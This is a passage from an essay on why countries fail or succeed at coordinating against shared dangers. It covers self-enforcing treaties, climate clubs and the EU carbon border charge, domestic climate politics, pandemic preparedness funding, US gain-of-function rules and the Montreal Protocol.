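A binding treaty would solve the ten-country problem if somebody could enforce it. Courts can enforce contracts between individuals, but no authority can penalize a country for breaking a treaty or stop it from leaving. A treaty therefore has to be a *self-enforcing agreement*, one that each member prefers to keep.

In the version of the example without a catastrophe, suppose that treaty members cut emissions only as long as this leaves them better off as a group. With six members, each gets 6, pays 5 and gains 1. If one leaves, the other five would only break even, so they would stop cutting. The country that left would then get 0 instead of 1, which gives it a reason to stay. A seventh country would get 2 inside the treaty but gets 6 for free outside it, so it has no reason to join and the treaty stays at six members.

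Changing the cost of a cut changes the size of the treaty in a surprising direction.

| Cost of a cut | Members of the stable treaty | Gain per member | Gain per country if all ten cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All ten countries join only when they gain almost nothing by joining. At a cost of 9.5, the treaty is barely worthwhile, so it ends if one member leaves, and every country has a reason to stay. At a cost of 2.5, three members can carry on without the others, so the other seven stay out.

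Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, found the same problem in more general models. He concluded that when many countries share a resource, treaties can do little to improve on what the countries would do separately. An overview published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, explains one of his examples. Ten identical countries choose how much to cut, and each additional unit costs more than the last. Treaty members choose the cuts that are best for them as a group, while each outsider considers only itself.

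The stable treaty in this example has three members. With four, each member would get 5,600, but a country that left would get 6,200. It would lose 2,400 in benefits because it and the other three would all cut less, but it would save 3,000 on its own cuts. With all ten countries in the treaty, each would get 20,000, compared with 3,800 without any treaty. The treaty of three achieves about 12% of that improvement.

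This result depends on several assumptions:

- Governments pursue only their own country's net benefit, and all countries are alike.
- Members can punish a country that leaves only by cutting less themselves, which also hurts them. They cannot use tariffs or other outside penalties.
- Damage grows smoothly with emissions, with no threshold that would make one country's departure disastrous.
- Countries do not pay each other to join.

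Other assumptions about costs and benefits can produce a stable treaty of any size, from no countries to all of them. But when there are many countries, the large treaties in these models still achieve little. Barrett also tried a model in which countries meet repeatedly and can punish cheating later. This helped less than one might expect, because he allowed only punishments that the other countries would still be willing to carry out when the time came.

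Payments between countries would help in principle, because those with the most to gain could compensate the rest. But they also give countries something new to fight over. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, gives the example of three regions that gain 300 together and make decisions by majority. They might agree on 100 each, until two of them propose 110 each for themselves and 80 for the third. A different majority can then undo that deal, and the cycle can repeat. In such a dispute, cooperation fails at dividing the costs, the fourth step from danger to joint action, even if all three regions want to cooperate.

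The Paris Agreement has nearly universal membership and no penalties for missing a pledge, as one would expect from Barrett's model. That does not prove the model right, because domestic politics could also produce a weak treaty, and some political scientists think free-riding is the wrong diagnosis.

### Emissions, outbreaks and vaccines

Emissions reductions are a *public good*, which means everyone benefits whether or not they contributed. Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) distinguishes public goods by how countries' efforts combine. The outcome can depend on the total effort, on the country that does least (the weakest link), or on the single best effort.

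A tonne of CO2 has the same effect wherever it is emitted, so warming depends on the world's total emissions. Every country can therefore leave the cutting to others, and large emitters can cancel out the cuts that others make. The original ten-country game has this structure.

Containing an outbreak depends mostly on the country with the weakest controls. A virus that escapes control in one country can reach all the others, so the efforts of nine careful governments may be wasted if the tenth does nothing. Polio has persisted in Afghanistan and Pakistan long after almost every other country eliminated it. Each country's effort may be essential, as in the version of the game in which all ten must act, so countries have less reason to free-ride. A government that wants to help may still fail because it lacks laboratories and nurses, and rich countries then have a selfish reason to pay for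 them.

This sorting is only approximate. New Zealand kept COVID-19 out for long periods by closing its border while the virus spread almost everywhere else. A government that can do this depends less on the weakest link and has less reason to help it.

Developing a vaccine depends on the single best effort, because once one team finds a formula that works, others can use that knowledge without repeating the research. A rich country may pay for all of the research because protecting its own people is worth the cost, even if everyone else benefits for free. This helps explain why COVID-19 vaccines were developed so quickly in 2020 without a treaty.

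Vaccine doses are different because two people cannot use the same dose, so during a shortage, each dose that one country buys is unavailable to others. COVAX, the joint purchasing pool, faced this problem. The talks on the PABS annex involve both problems, because anyone can copy a genetic sequence, but vaccine doses are scarce at first.

An alarm should therefore help most when countries are willing to act together but unsure whether the others will, as may be the case when containing an outbreak. It is less necessary for developing a vaccine, because one frightened rich country can pay for that alone. It helps least in deciding who cuts emissions or who gets the first doses.

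### Nordhaus's club

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed a "climate club" to change countries' incentives to cut emissions. Members would agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of CO2 and put a small tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into a product, because its purpose is to make staying out of the club expensive.

Nordhaus estimated that countries of realistic sizes, acting alone, would set an average carbon price of about 12% of the efficient level, because each would count only its own share of the damage. With ten equal countries, each would ignore nine tenths of the harm it causes, and the average price would be 10% of the efficient level. Treaties without penalties improve little on this, since only groups of two or three countries are stable in his simple model.

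He then simulated clubs among 15 regions, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10%. Without a tariff, no region joined at any price. At a carbon price of $25, a 3% tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved nearly all of them. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region, because for many of them cutting emissions that much cost more than they would lose from the tariff.

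In one of Nordhaus's examples, the other high-income countries have already joined a club with a $25 carbon price. Joining would leave the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if it had a 4% tariff. Most of that difference comes from the tariffs the United States could charge the remaining outsiders, a benefit that disappears as they join. But Nordhaus estimates that even a 2% tariff would cost the United States $10 billion a year if it were the only country outside.

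If every region joined, the $50 price would reduce emissions by 36% from their expected level and the $100 price by 72%. UNEP's lowest-overshoot path requires a 45% cut by 2035. The baselines differ, and clean technology has become much cheaper since 2011, the base year of Nordhaus's model. Still, the figures suggest that the club works most reliably for cuts smaller than the world now needs.

The model also assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. Nordhaus wants governments to change international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, which would itself require a difficult agreement. Barrett (2008) argues in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy, and prefers separate, linked agreements on individual parts of the problem. His objection looks stronger after 2025, when the United States imposed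 tariffs far above those in Nordhaus's model and China and Canada responded with their own.

Trade penalties have worked before, in the treaty that protects the ozone layer. If a club reached a critical size, the ten-country game would become an assurance game, because each country would want to be a member as long as enough others were.

### The European border charge

The European Union's carbon border adjustment mechanism (CBAM) is the closest thing to a climate club in operation. It has charged importers for emissions since 1 January 2026. European producers in industries such as steel must hold permits for their emissions under the EU's carbon market, though many still receive some of them free. The border charge is meant to stop production from moving to countries where polluting is cheaper.

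The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen. An importer declares the emissions from making the product and buys certificates at a price based on the EU's carbon market, according to Mondaq's *European Union Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)*. Importers of no more than 50 tonnes of covered goods a year are exempt, but the exemption doesn't apply to electricity or hydrogen. An importer can deduct any carbon price the producer has already paid abroad.

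On 1 December 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and parliament reached a provisional deal to extend the charge to 417 more products, made largely of steel or aluminium, from 2028. According to EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to revise EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026), this would raise the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year. The charge would still apply to only about a tenth of the goods the EU imports. Governments and parliament have yet to adopt the deal formally. Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026) reports that the deal would allow temporary exemptions in "serious and unforeseen circumstances". Norway and Iceland will join the scheme on 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*.

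CBAM charges for the carbon in particular products, while the tariff in Nordhaus's club would apply to everything a non-member sells to members. Nordhaus rejected carbon-based charges as a way to attract members because most of a country's emissions come from goods and services it never exports. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so a border charge would put almost no pressure on its coal plants.

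Chinese steel shows the same problem. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, a report for the climate research group Sandbag, Neder (2026) estimates that the exports covered by the current charge amount to 0.8% of China's flat steel production. If Chinese exports were as carbon-intensive as the national average, the fees on all covered goods would reach about €1.4 billion a year by 2034. Exporters would recover part of this through higher prices in Europe. If China sent only its cleanest products, the fees would fall to about €300 million, and its exporters would gain overall.

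A company could do that without cutting its total emissions, by selling its clean steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere. Trade lawyers call this "resource shuffling". Mondaq's *EU's CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* (2026) reports that EU governments wanted importers of high-risk goods to show that no harmful shuffling had occurred. The December deal provides for better tracing and action against abuse.

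The EU's deduction for carbon prices paid abroad may do more to spread climate policy than the border charge itself. A government that introduces its own carbon price can keep money that would otherwise go to Europe. New EU rules recognise carbon-pricing systems in China, India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Turkey, according to SteelOrbis' *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*. In 2025 China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium, and Turkey passed a law to create one. Both countries also had other reasons, so the border charge can only partly explain their decisions.

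The rules count only what producers pay after subtracting free permits and refunds. Neder therefore expects very small deductions for Chinese companies, which receive most of their permits free. China could get larger deductions by making its companies pay for more of their permits, but that would raise costs for the whole steel industry to save money on less than 1% of its flat steel.

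## Domestic politics: organised losers and fading attention

In the games between countries, each government is one player with a single list of costs and benefits. Inside a country, those costs and benefits fall on different people. If China made its steelmakers pay for more of their emissions permits, they would lose money, makers of wind turbines might gain, and both would lobby the government. Some political scientists think fights like this decide climate policy, and that governments care much less about what other countries do than players in the games do.

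### Winners and losers at home

*Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger, 2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with policymakers, and concluded that the evidence for free-riding is weak for such an influential theory. It explains climate policy by *distributive conflict* instead. A carbon tax takes money from some groups and benefits others, and a government acts when the winners are stronger than the losers.

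If fear of free-riders drove climate policy, they argue, governments would cut emissions when others cut and ease off when others did. Governments would also wait for a treaty that restrained free-riders before doing anything costly. If domestic conflict drove policy, it would change mainly when power changed hands at home. The table compares these expectations with some well-known episodes.

| Situation | Fear of free-riders | Domestic conflict | What happened |
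|---|---|---|---|
| The United States rejects the Kyoto Protocol in 2001 | Others ease off too | Others carry on | The EU, Japan and Canada ratified it in 2002 |
| No treaty restrains free-riders | Governments wait | Some governments act anyway | Finland, Norway, Sweden and Denmark taxed carbon between 1990 and 1992 |
| A new party takes power while other countries carry on | Little change | Policy may reverse | Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014 |

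The American rejection of Kyoto shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. President George W. Bush told senators in March 2001 that the treaty exempted most of the world, including China and India, and would seriously harm the American economy. At face value, he was objecting to free-riders. But oil companies and other industries had lobbied against the treaty for years, and a State Department briefing paper from that June advised an official to tell one industry group that its input had influenced Bush. The free-rider objection may have been his real reason, or it may have been a more acceptable argument for people who would have opposed any limit on emissions.

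Canada's withdrawal is similarly ambiguous. Its government pointed out in 2011 that Kyoto did not bind the United States or China, which resembles the matching behaviour that Aklin and Mildenberger say is missing. But Prime Minister Stephen Harper represented a district in Calgary, the centre of the Canadian oil industry, and had opposed the treaty for years. Aklin and Mildenberger acknowledge that subtler versions of the free-riding theory predict much the same behaviour as their own theory does. They still think climate diplomats have spent thirty years worrying too much about countries that cheat, according to BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics*.

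### Whether this was a fair test

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, replied that standard free-riding models predict neither matching nor inaction without a treaty. If so, the absence of these patterns is not evidence either way about whether governments free-ride.

In the ten-country game, a country has no reason to match other countries' cuts, because each cut costs it more than it gets back whatever the others do. In models where each additional cut is worth less than the last, a country cuts less when others cut more. Those models would predict that other countries cut slightly more after the American exit. The early Scandinavian carbon taxes are also consistent with the theory, since Nordhaus expected governments to set low carbon prices even without a treaty.

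Aklin and Mildenberger replied the same year in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. They have a point about the burden of proof. Free-riding would produce weak policies around the world, but so would strong coal lobbies in every country.

In *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, Melnick (2025) tested the prediction that countries do less when others do more. He compared climate laws in about 200 countries from 1990 to 2024, and the strictness of environmental policy in smaller groups of countries. He found that countries did more after others had done more. When average strictness elsewhere was one point higher on a scale from 0 to 6, a country's own policy was about 0.9 points stricter the following year.

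Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other whether green policies are worthwhile. He warns that his correlations do not prove causation. He allowed for a separate time trend in each country, but a sudden fall in solar panel prices could still lead many governments to act at about the same time without learning from each other. His model keeps the incentive to free-ride and adds learning, so a positive correlation means only that learning outweighs free-riding on average.

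*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, by Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, reports three experiments on public responses to climate pledges across ten major emitting countries. Unconditional pledges made people in other countries more supportive of ambitious policy. Conditional promises, in which a country offers to act if others do, did not, although an assurance game would seem to call for them. The experiments measured opinion, not government action, but they suggest that leading by example may win over foreign voters more easily than bargaining does.

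Both theories can be true. Polluters can dominate politics in every country while each government also ignores the harm its emissions do abroad. But the theories differ on what an alarm could achieve. A government that free-rides with full knowledge of the danger has little to learn from an alarm, but an alarm could change the outcome of a domestic political fight by strengthening one side.

### Coal plants and coastal property

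*Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change* (Colgan, Green and Hale, 2021) distinguishes the two sides in climate politics by the assets they own. "Climate-forcing" assets, such as coal plants and oil fields, contribute to warming and lose value when governments restrict emissions. "Climate-vulnerable" assets, such as coastal property, lose value as the planet warms. The paper calls this politics "existential" because owners of either kind could eventually lose everything. So far, owners of climate-forcing assets have been more politically effective. But asset values change as warming and climate policy advance, and the balance of power can change with them, for example when a coal company goes bankrupt and can no longer pay lobbyists.

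An alarm might speed this up by showing owners of vulnerable property how much they stand to lose. But the evidence that such owners organise is weak. Van 't Klooster and Hochstenbach (2026) point out that banks and insurers still help finance fossil fuels and have recently abandoned major decarbonisation initiatives. Ski resorts have rarely become centres of climate activism, and highly exposed coastal states in the United States keep voting for politicians who deny climate change. A critique published by E-International Relations adds that the low-lying Netherlands has been fairly unenthusiastic about climate policy, and that even the Maldives has campaigned far better abroad than it has acted at home.

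Free-riding may explain part of this. Suppose a coal company and a beach hotel in the same country are each worth $100 million. A national ban on coal would make the company worthless. Because most emissions come from other countries, the ban would reduce the hotel's chance of being lost to the sea by perhaps one percentage point, which is worth $1 million. The company would be willing to spend a hundred times as much to stop the ban as the hotel would to secure it. The ban would also protect every other hotel on the coast, so each owner can hope that the others will pay for the campaign.

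### Australia's carbon price

In Australia, one of the world's largest coal exporters, this fight helped reverse a policy of emissions trading that both main parties had promised before the 2007 election. In 2009, the conservative opposition replaced its leader, Malcolm Turnbull, who supported the government's scheme, with Tony Abbott, who opposed it and won by one vote. The Senate rejected the scheme the next day, with the Greens also voting against it because they thought it too weak. In 2010, mining companies spent about A$22 million on a campaign against a new tax on their profits, and Prime Minister Kevin Rudd lost his job within weeks.

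His successor, Julia Gillard, introduced a carbon price in July 2012, charging a few hundred large emitters A$23 a tonne. To reduce opposition, the government cut taxes and raised benefits for households, gave exporters free permits and compensated the dirtiest coal power stations. Abbott campaigned to "axe the tax", led the opposition to power in the 2013 election and repealed the carbon price in July 2014. He argued that Australia was moving ahead of the world, but California and several Chinese cities had just started carbon markets.

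Australia's 2019–20 bushfires burned an area about the size of the United Kingdom, killed 33 people directly and filled Sydney with smoke for weeks. Nearly four in five Australians told pollsters that the fires had affected them or people close to them. The government still kept its 2030 emissions target unchanged, and within months COVID-19 had taken over the news. Labor won the 2022 election and wrote a stronger target into law, but it is unclear how much the fires contributed to its victory. In November 2025, both conservative opposition parties dropped their commitment to net-zero emissions by 2050.

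### Why an alarm fades

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. He called this the "issue-attention cycle" and divided it into five stages:

1. The problem exists and worries experts, but most people ignore it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that society can solve the problem.
3. People realise what a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
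4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored, usually while another problem is entering its second stage.
5. The problem gets little attention, though institutions that governments created during the excitement may keep working on it.

Downs thought a problem was likely to follow this path if most people did not suffer much from it, if its causes benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it stopped being exciting. Pandemic preparedness fits this description well once the emergency is over, because people rarely notice empty stockpiles when there is no outbreak.

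Voters can make the problem worse. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared county-level results of American presidential elections with natural disasters and federal disaster spending. The president's party gained votes where the government had paid for disaster relief. It gained none for spending on preparedness, although Healy and Malhotra estimated that each $1 spent on preparedness reduced future damage by about $15. Over the two decades they studied, the government spent roughly $3 billion a year on relief and $200 million on preparedness.

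The $15 figure is based on disasters such as floods and storms and may not apply to pandemics. Later researchers disagree about why voters fail to reward preparedness. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) reports Bechtel and Mannino's finding that living through a disaster made little difference to people's support for preparedness spending. Opponents tended to lack information about its advantages over relief. If these findings hold, another disaster would not by itself create much demand for prevention.

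According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found in 2022 that voters valued preparedness as much as relief and that legislators underestimated this support. This need not contradict the election results, because someone can favour flood defences in a survey and forget who built them by election day.

### Preparedness money after COVID-19

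American spending on preparedness had already risen and fallen once before COVID-19. After the attacks of September 11 and the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress gave states about $940 million in 2002 to prepare for health emergencies. By 2020 the regular budget for these grants had fallen to $675 million.

During the pandemic, Congress approved about $4.6 trillion in emergency spending, most of it to support households, businesses and local governments. In September 2021, the Biden administration proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for future pandemics. This was about 1.4% of the emergency spending, but Congress never funded the plan. The state grants rose to $735 million by 2023, less than half their 2002 value after inflation.

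President Trump's second administration went further. In March 2025, it moved to cancel about $11 billion in pandemic-era health grants, mostly to states, prompting lawsuits. It also asked Congress to end the CDC's preparedness programme in the 2026 budget, but Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to the agency.

The administration also cancelled vaccine programmes. In May 2025, it ended contracts with Moderna worth up to $766 million for vaccines against bird flu and other pandemic influenza viruses. In August it began winding down 22 projects worth nearly $500 million that used mRNA, the technology behind the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. CEPI, one of the partnerships behind COVAX, later offered Moderna up to $54 million to continue its bird flu work. The administration had, however, announced $500 million for vaccines based on older, inactivated-virus methods.

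Downs's cycle of rising and fading attention explains the missing $65 billion better than it explains these cancellations. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had opposed COVID-19 vaccines for years and argued that mRNA vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections. The pandemic had created a political movement against some of the tools that governments used to fight it, and that movement now had power over the budget.

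International funding has been small from the start. In 2022, WHO and the World Bank estimated that poorer countries needed an additional $10.5 billion a year from abroad to prepare for pandemics. Governments set up the Pandemic Fund that September to provide part of it. By the end of 2024, donors had pledged about $3 billion in total, less than a third of one year's estimated need. The United States made about two thirds of the nearly $1 billion in new pledges in 2024, shortly before Trump returned to office. Total aid for health in poorer countries, of which preparedness is a small part, fell from about $80 billion in 2021 to an estimated $39 billion in 2025.

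Europe kept more of what it had built. In 2021 the European Union created a health emergency authority with about €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. Downs expected this kind of institution to outlast public interest. But in 2024 EU governments took €1 billion from the EU's wider health programme to help pay for other priorities, including aid to Ukraine.

### The rules on gain-of-function research

In 2022 Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, cited gain-of-function research as a lesson that governments had failed to learn. The United States has since changed its rules on such research, but the process has been slow and partisan, even though a rule against dangerous experiments costs much less than a stockpile of vaccines and might be expected to follow a pandemic quickly.

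In 2011, two laboratories announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which alarmed many scientists. In the summer of 2014, government laboratories had a series of accidents. Staff at the CDC may have been exposed to live anthrax, another CDC laboratory contaminated a flu sample with H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the campus of the National Institutes of Health. Nobody fell ill. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

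The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and replaced it with a special review of risky proposals, which examined only a handful of projects. In January 2020 it asked an advisory board to look at the rules again, but the pandemic interrupted the work. The board resumed in 2022 and recommended broader oversight in early 2023, and the White House issued a stricter policy in May 2024. By then, Congress had barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in certain countries, including China.

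President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order stopped federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries of concern, paused it elsewhere and called for a new policy within 120 days. By then the administration had endorsed the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan. NIH suspended 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, and they remain on hold, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu.

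The new policy, dated 20 July 2026, came out almost eleven months late. It describes some research as too risky to do "domestically or abroad in any circumstance" (United States Government, 2026). Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier rules applied mainly to a list of pathogens, while the new ones cover any biological agent and focus on what an experiment might produce. The policy bars federal money for seven kinds of dangerous work, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or escape the immune system. It also bars funding for reviving extinct pathogens and for "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules.

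In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. But research that might fall under the ban can still be funded after reviews by the scientist's institution, the funding agency and an independent body, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years.

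Even some scientists who want tighter control are unhappy. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told a Chinese magazine in an article republished by Huxiu that the policy could prove too lax or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to deter all research on infectious diseases. The suspension of tuberculosis projects partly supports her view, since tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it.

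The policy covers research that the federal government funds and some other work at institutions that receive federal money. The law firm Jones Day (2026) reported in November that the government acknowledges that only new legislation could stop all such research by American organisations. A later president could replace the policy as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. No treaty restricts these experiments unless they are part of a weapons programme, so a foreign laboratory with its own funding can continue them.

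The pandemic changed American rules on risky pathogen research, but the first new policy came more than four years after the virus appeared. In 2014, by contrast, the government paused funding for some of this research within four months of laboratory accidents that harmed nobody. Everyone could see that laboratories had made mistakes, and the pause affected only a small number of projects, so it met little opposition. After COVID-19, people disagreed about whether a laboratory was involved, and the disagreement became partisan.

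### What another alarm could change

A second pandemic with a proven laboratory origin would remove that disagreement and could win the votes for a law that also covers private research. A pandemic that clearly came from farm animals would do much less for laboratory safety, and might weaken the case for the present rules. It would mainly put pressure on farmers and the animal trade, giving them reason to organise against new restrictions, much as Australia's mining companies did.

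A terrible summer could bring more voters to the polls over climate change and persuade insurers to stop covering exposed property. It would not reduce a coal mine's value to its owner, who would have more reason to fight strict limits if they looked likely. Compensation can soften that opposition, but Australia had already offered substantial compensation when voters elected a government that promised to repeal the country's carbon price.

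Governments also have only a limited time after any alarm before public attention fades. They can use it to commit money for several years and to build institutions that are hard to close, as the European Union did with its health emergency authority. This works better if they already have a plan drafted. The Biden administration published its $65 billion plan in September 2021, eighteen months after the lockdowns began, when Congress was already arguing about the cost of the administration's other programmes.

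## Alarms that were followed by agreements

Climate change and COVID-19 cannot show that alarms never work, because both were chosen as examples of failed coordination. Governments have also reached agreements soon after an alarm, most famously on protecting the ozone layer. Those cases show where an alarm may have helped and what else was in place at the time.

### From a hypothesis to the Montreal Protocol

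Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. CFCs are so stable that they drift up intact to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone and comes out of the reaction unchanged, so one atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

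Americans acted on the hypothesis that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) deplete the ozone layer before it was confirmed. They cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1978 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs in most spray cans. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, points out that skin cancer is easy to picture and that spray cans are easy to give up. European governments did much less. Benedick (2005), the former chief American negotiator, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* that company executives often served on European delegations, and that his team once found an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer.

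In March 1985, 20 countries signed a convention in Vienna that set no limits on CFCs, but governments agreed to aim for a protocol on controls within two years. In May, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower in early spring than in the 1960s, a loss now known as the "ozone hole".

Formal negotiations on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986. The United States proposed cutting CFCs by 95%, while the European Community wanted only a freeze. President Reagan's cabinet was divided, with Interior Secretary Donald Hodel leading the opponents of strict controls. Documents in the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) show that a May 1987 memo from Reagan's economic advisers helped defeat Hodel's side. The advisers estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths,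 with benefits roughly 100 times the costs, and that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives. Officials also expected that without a treaty, the courts would force the EPA to restrict CFCs in the United States alone, which would put American companies at a disadvantage. In June, Reagan approved every option the State Department and the EPA both supported.

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. Industrialised countries promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by the late 1990s and, from 1992, to freeze their use of halons, related chemicals common in fire extinguishers. The protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries, together responsible for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to make cuts almost by itself. Members also agreed to stop buying CFCs from non-members, which made staying out expensive.

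The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits on CFCs. India and China had objected that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. In 1990 governments added a fund to help poorer countries switch to substitutes. It started with $160 million for three years, with another $80 million to follow if China and India joined the protocol, which both soon did.

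It also helped that a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. DuPont, the largest, had about a quarter of the market. These companies were well placed to sell the substitutes, an option that coal companies do not have. In September 1986, an alliance of about 500 American producers and users of CFCs accepted international controls. Falkner (2005), who studied the role of business in the talks, concludes that global corporations can help solve environmental problems as well as cause them.

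In 1990 governments went further and agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and in 1992 industrialised countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. World production of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.2 million tons in 1986 to 23,000 in 2016, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Every country has joined the Protocol. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell soon afterwards. The ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 level in the 2060s. This is a coordinated response by the definition used here, because the main actors made commitments that matched the danger and have largely kept them.

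### How much the ozone hole moved the negotiators

According to the official American account, negotiators of the Montreal Protocol left the Antarctic ozone hole out of the talks. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, says most scientists then considered the hole an anomaly because it did not fit their models and might have had natural causes. An expedition was still taking measurements in Antarctica when delegates settled the final text, and announced its first results about two weeks after the signing. Proof that CFCs were responsible came in March 1988. Benedick therefore describes the protocol as preventive action based on a theory.

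Others think the ozone hole mattered a great deal. Sunstein cites research that found it "dramatically transformed" the politics of the negotiations. NASA turned its satellite data into coloured maps, which newspapers and television showed from late 1985. Robert Watson, the NASA scientist who led the international ozone assessments, showed pictures of the hole to delegates. One of them later compared the delegates to a jury told to disregard evidence it has already heard.

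Both accounts come partly from people looking back on their own success, and Benedick had reason to stress his side's foresight. The dates are more reliable. The American spray-can ban came seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, and governments had set their two-year timetable two months before the report, so the hole cannot have started the process. The argument in the economists' memo did not depend on the hole either, because it was based on the skin cancers that a general thinning of the ozone layer would cause.

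The ozone hole probably made it harder for Europeans to keep resisting, although nobody can measure by how much. Its effect after the signing is clearer. Within days of the March 1988 findings, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and two years later governments replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out. Scientists could now also give governments a clear target, which was to bring chlorine over Antarctica down from the level then, 3 parts per billion, to about 2. It had risen from 0.6 to about 2 without visible harm before the ozone collapsed.

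Governments made their first agreement before the danger was unmistakable and strengthened it once it was. This fits Grace's view that people can act on a risk without a fire alarm. It also suggests that a clear signal can speed up an existing agreement.

### Sunstein's comparison with Kyoto

Ten years after Montreal, many of the same governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol, with much poorer results. Sunstein attributes the difference mainly to what each treaty offered the United States. His figures for Montreal come from the EPA, and those for Kyoto from estimates by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

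| | Benefits to the United States (billions) | Costs to the United States (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, with all members complying | $3,575 | $21 |
| Montreal's terms, United States acting alone | $1,373 | $21 |
| Kyoto, with all members complying | $12 | $325 |
| Kyoto's terms, United States acting alone | about $0 | $325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.

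On these numbers, cutting CFCs was worth 65 times its cost to the United States even if no other country did the same, so protecting the ozone layer was not a prisoner's dilemma for the United States. The country still needed the treaty in the long run. The EPA expected the world to lose 50% of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49% if only the United States acted, and 1.2% under the treaty.

The theory also explains why the United States and Europe switched sides. The United States pressed for strict limits to protect the ozone layer while Europeans urged caution, and their positions on climate were largely reversed. National interest can explain both cases, but a general difference in concern for the environment cannot. American companies were ahead on CFC substitutes, while Germany and Britain had already cut their greenhouse gas emissions for other reasons before they signed at Kyoto.

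Sunstein admits that the figures are open to dispute and that few senators relied on formal calculations. His argument requires only that many people thought Montreal was a bargain and Kyoto was not. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change, which also comes from a far wider range of activities than ozone depletion.

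The comparison also treats the treaty's benefits as a measure of the danger. Kyoto's benefits look tiny largely because it required only modest cuts and exempted China and India. Nordhaus and Boyer therefore expected it to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. A stronger treaty would have brought larger benefits but also cost more, and the United States would still have gained little by acting alone.

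### Whether the treaty made its own success cheap

If the treaty itself made CFC substitutes cheap, then low costs were partly a result of cooperation, and not only a cause of it as in Sunstein's explanation. In *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements*, Dugoua (2025) compared research on CFC substitutes with research on molecules that had similar uses but were unrelated to ozone. In an earlier version of the paper, she reports that after the treaty was signed, patents on the substitutes rose by 400% and scientific articles by 500% relative to the comparison group. According to a London School of Economics summary, almost all of the science and innovation on substitutes came after Montreal.

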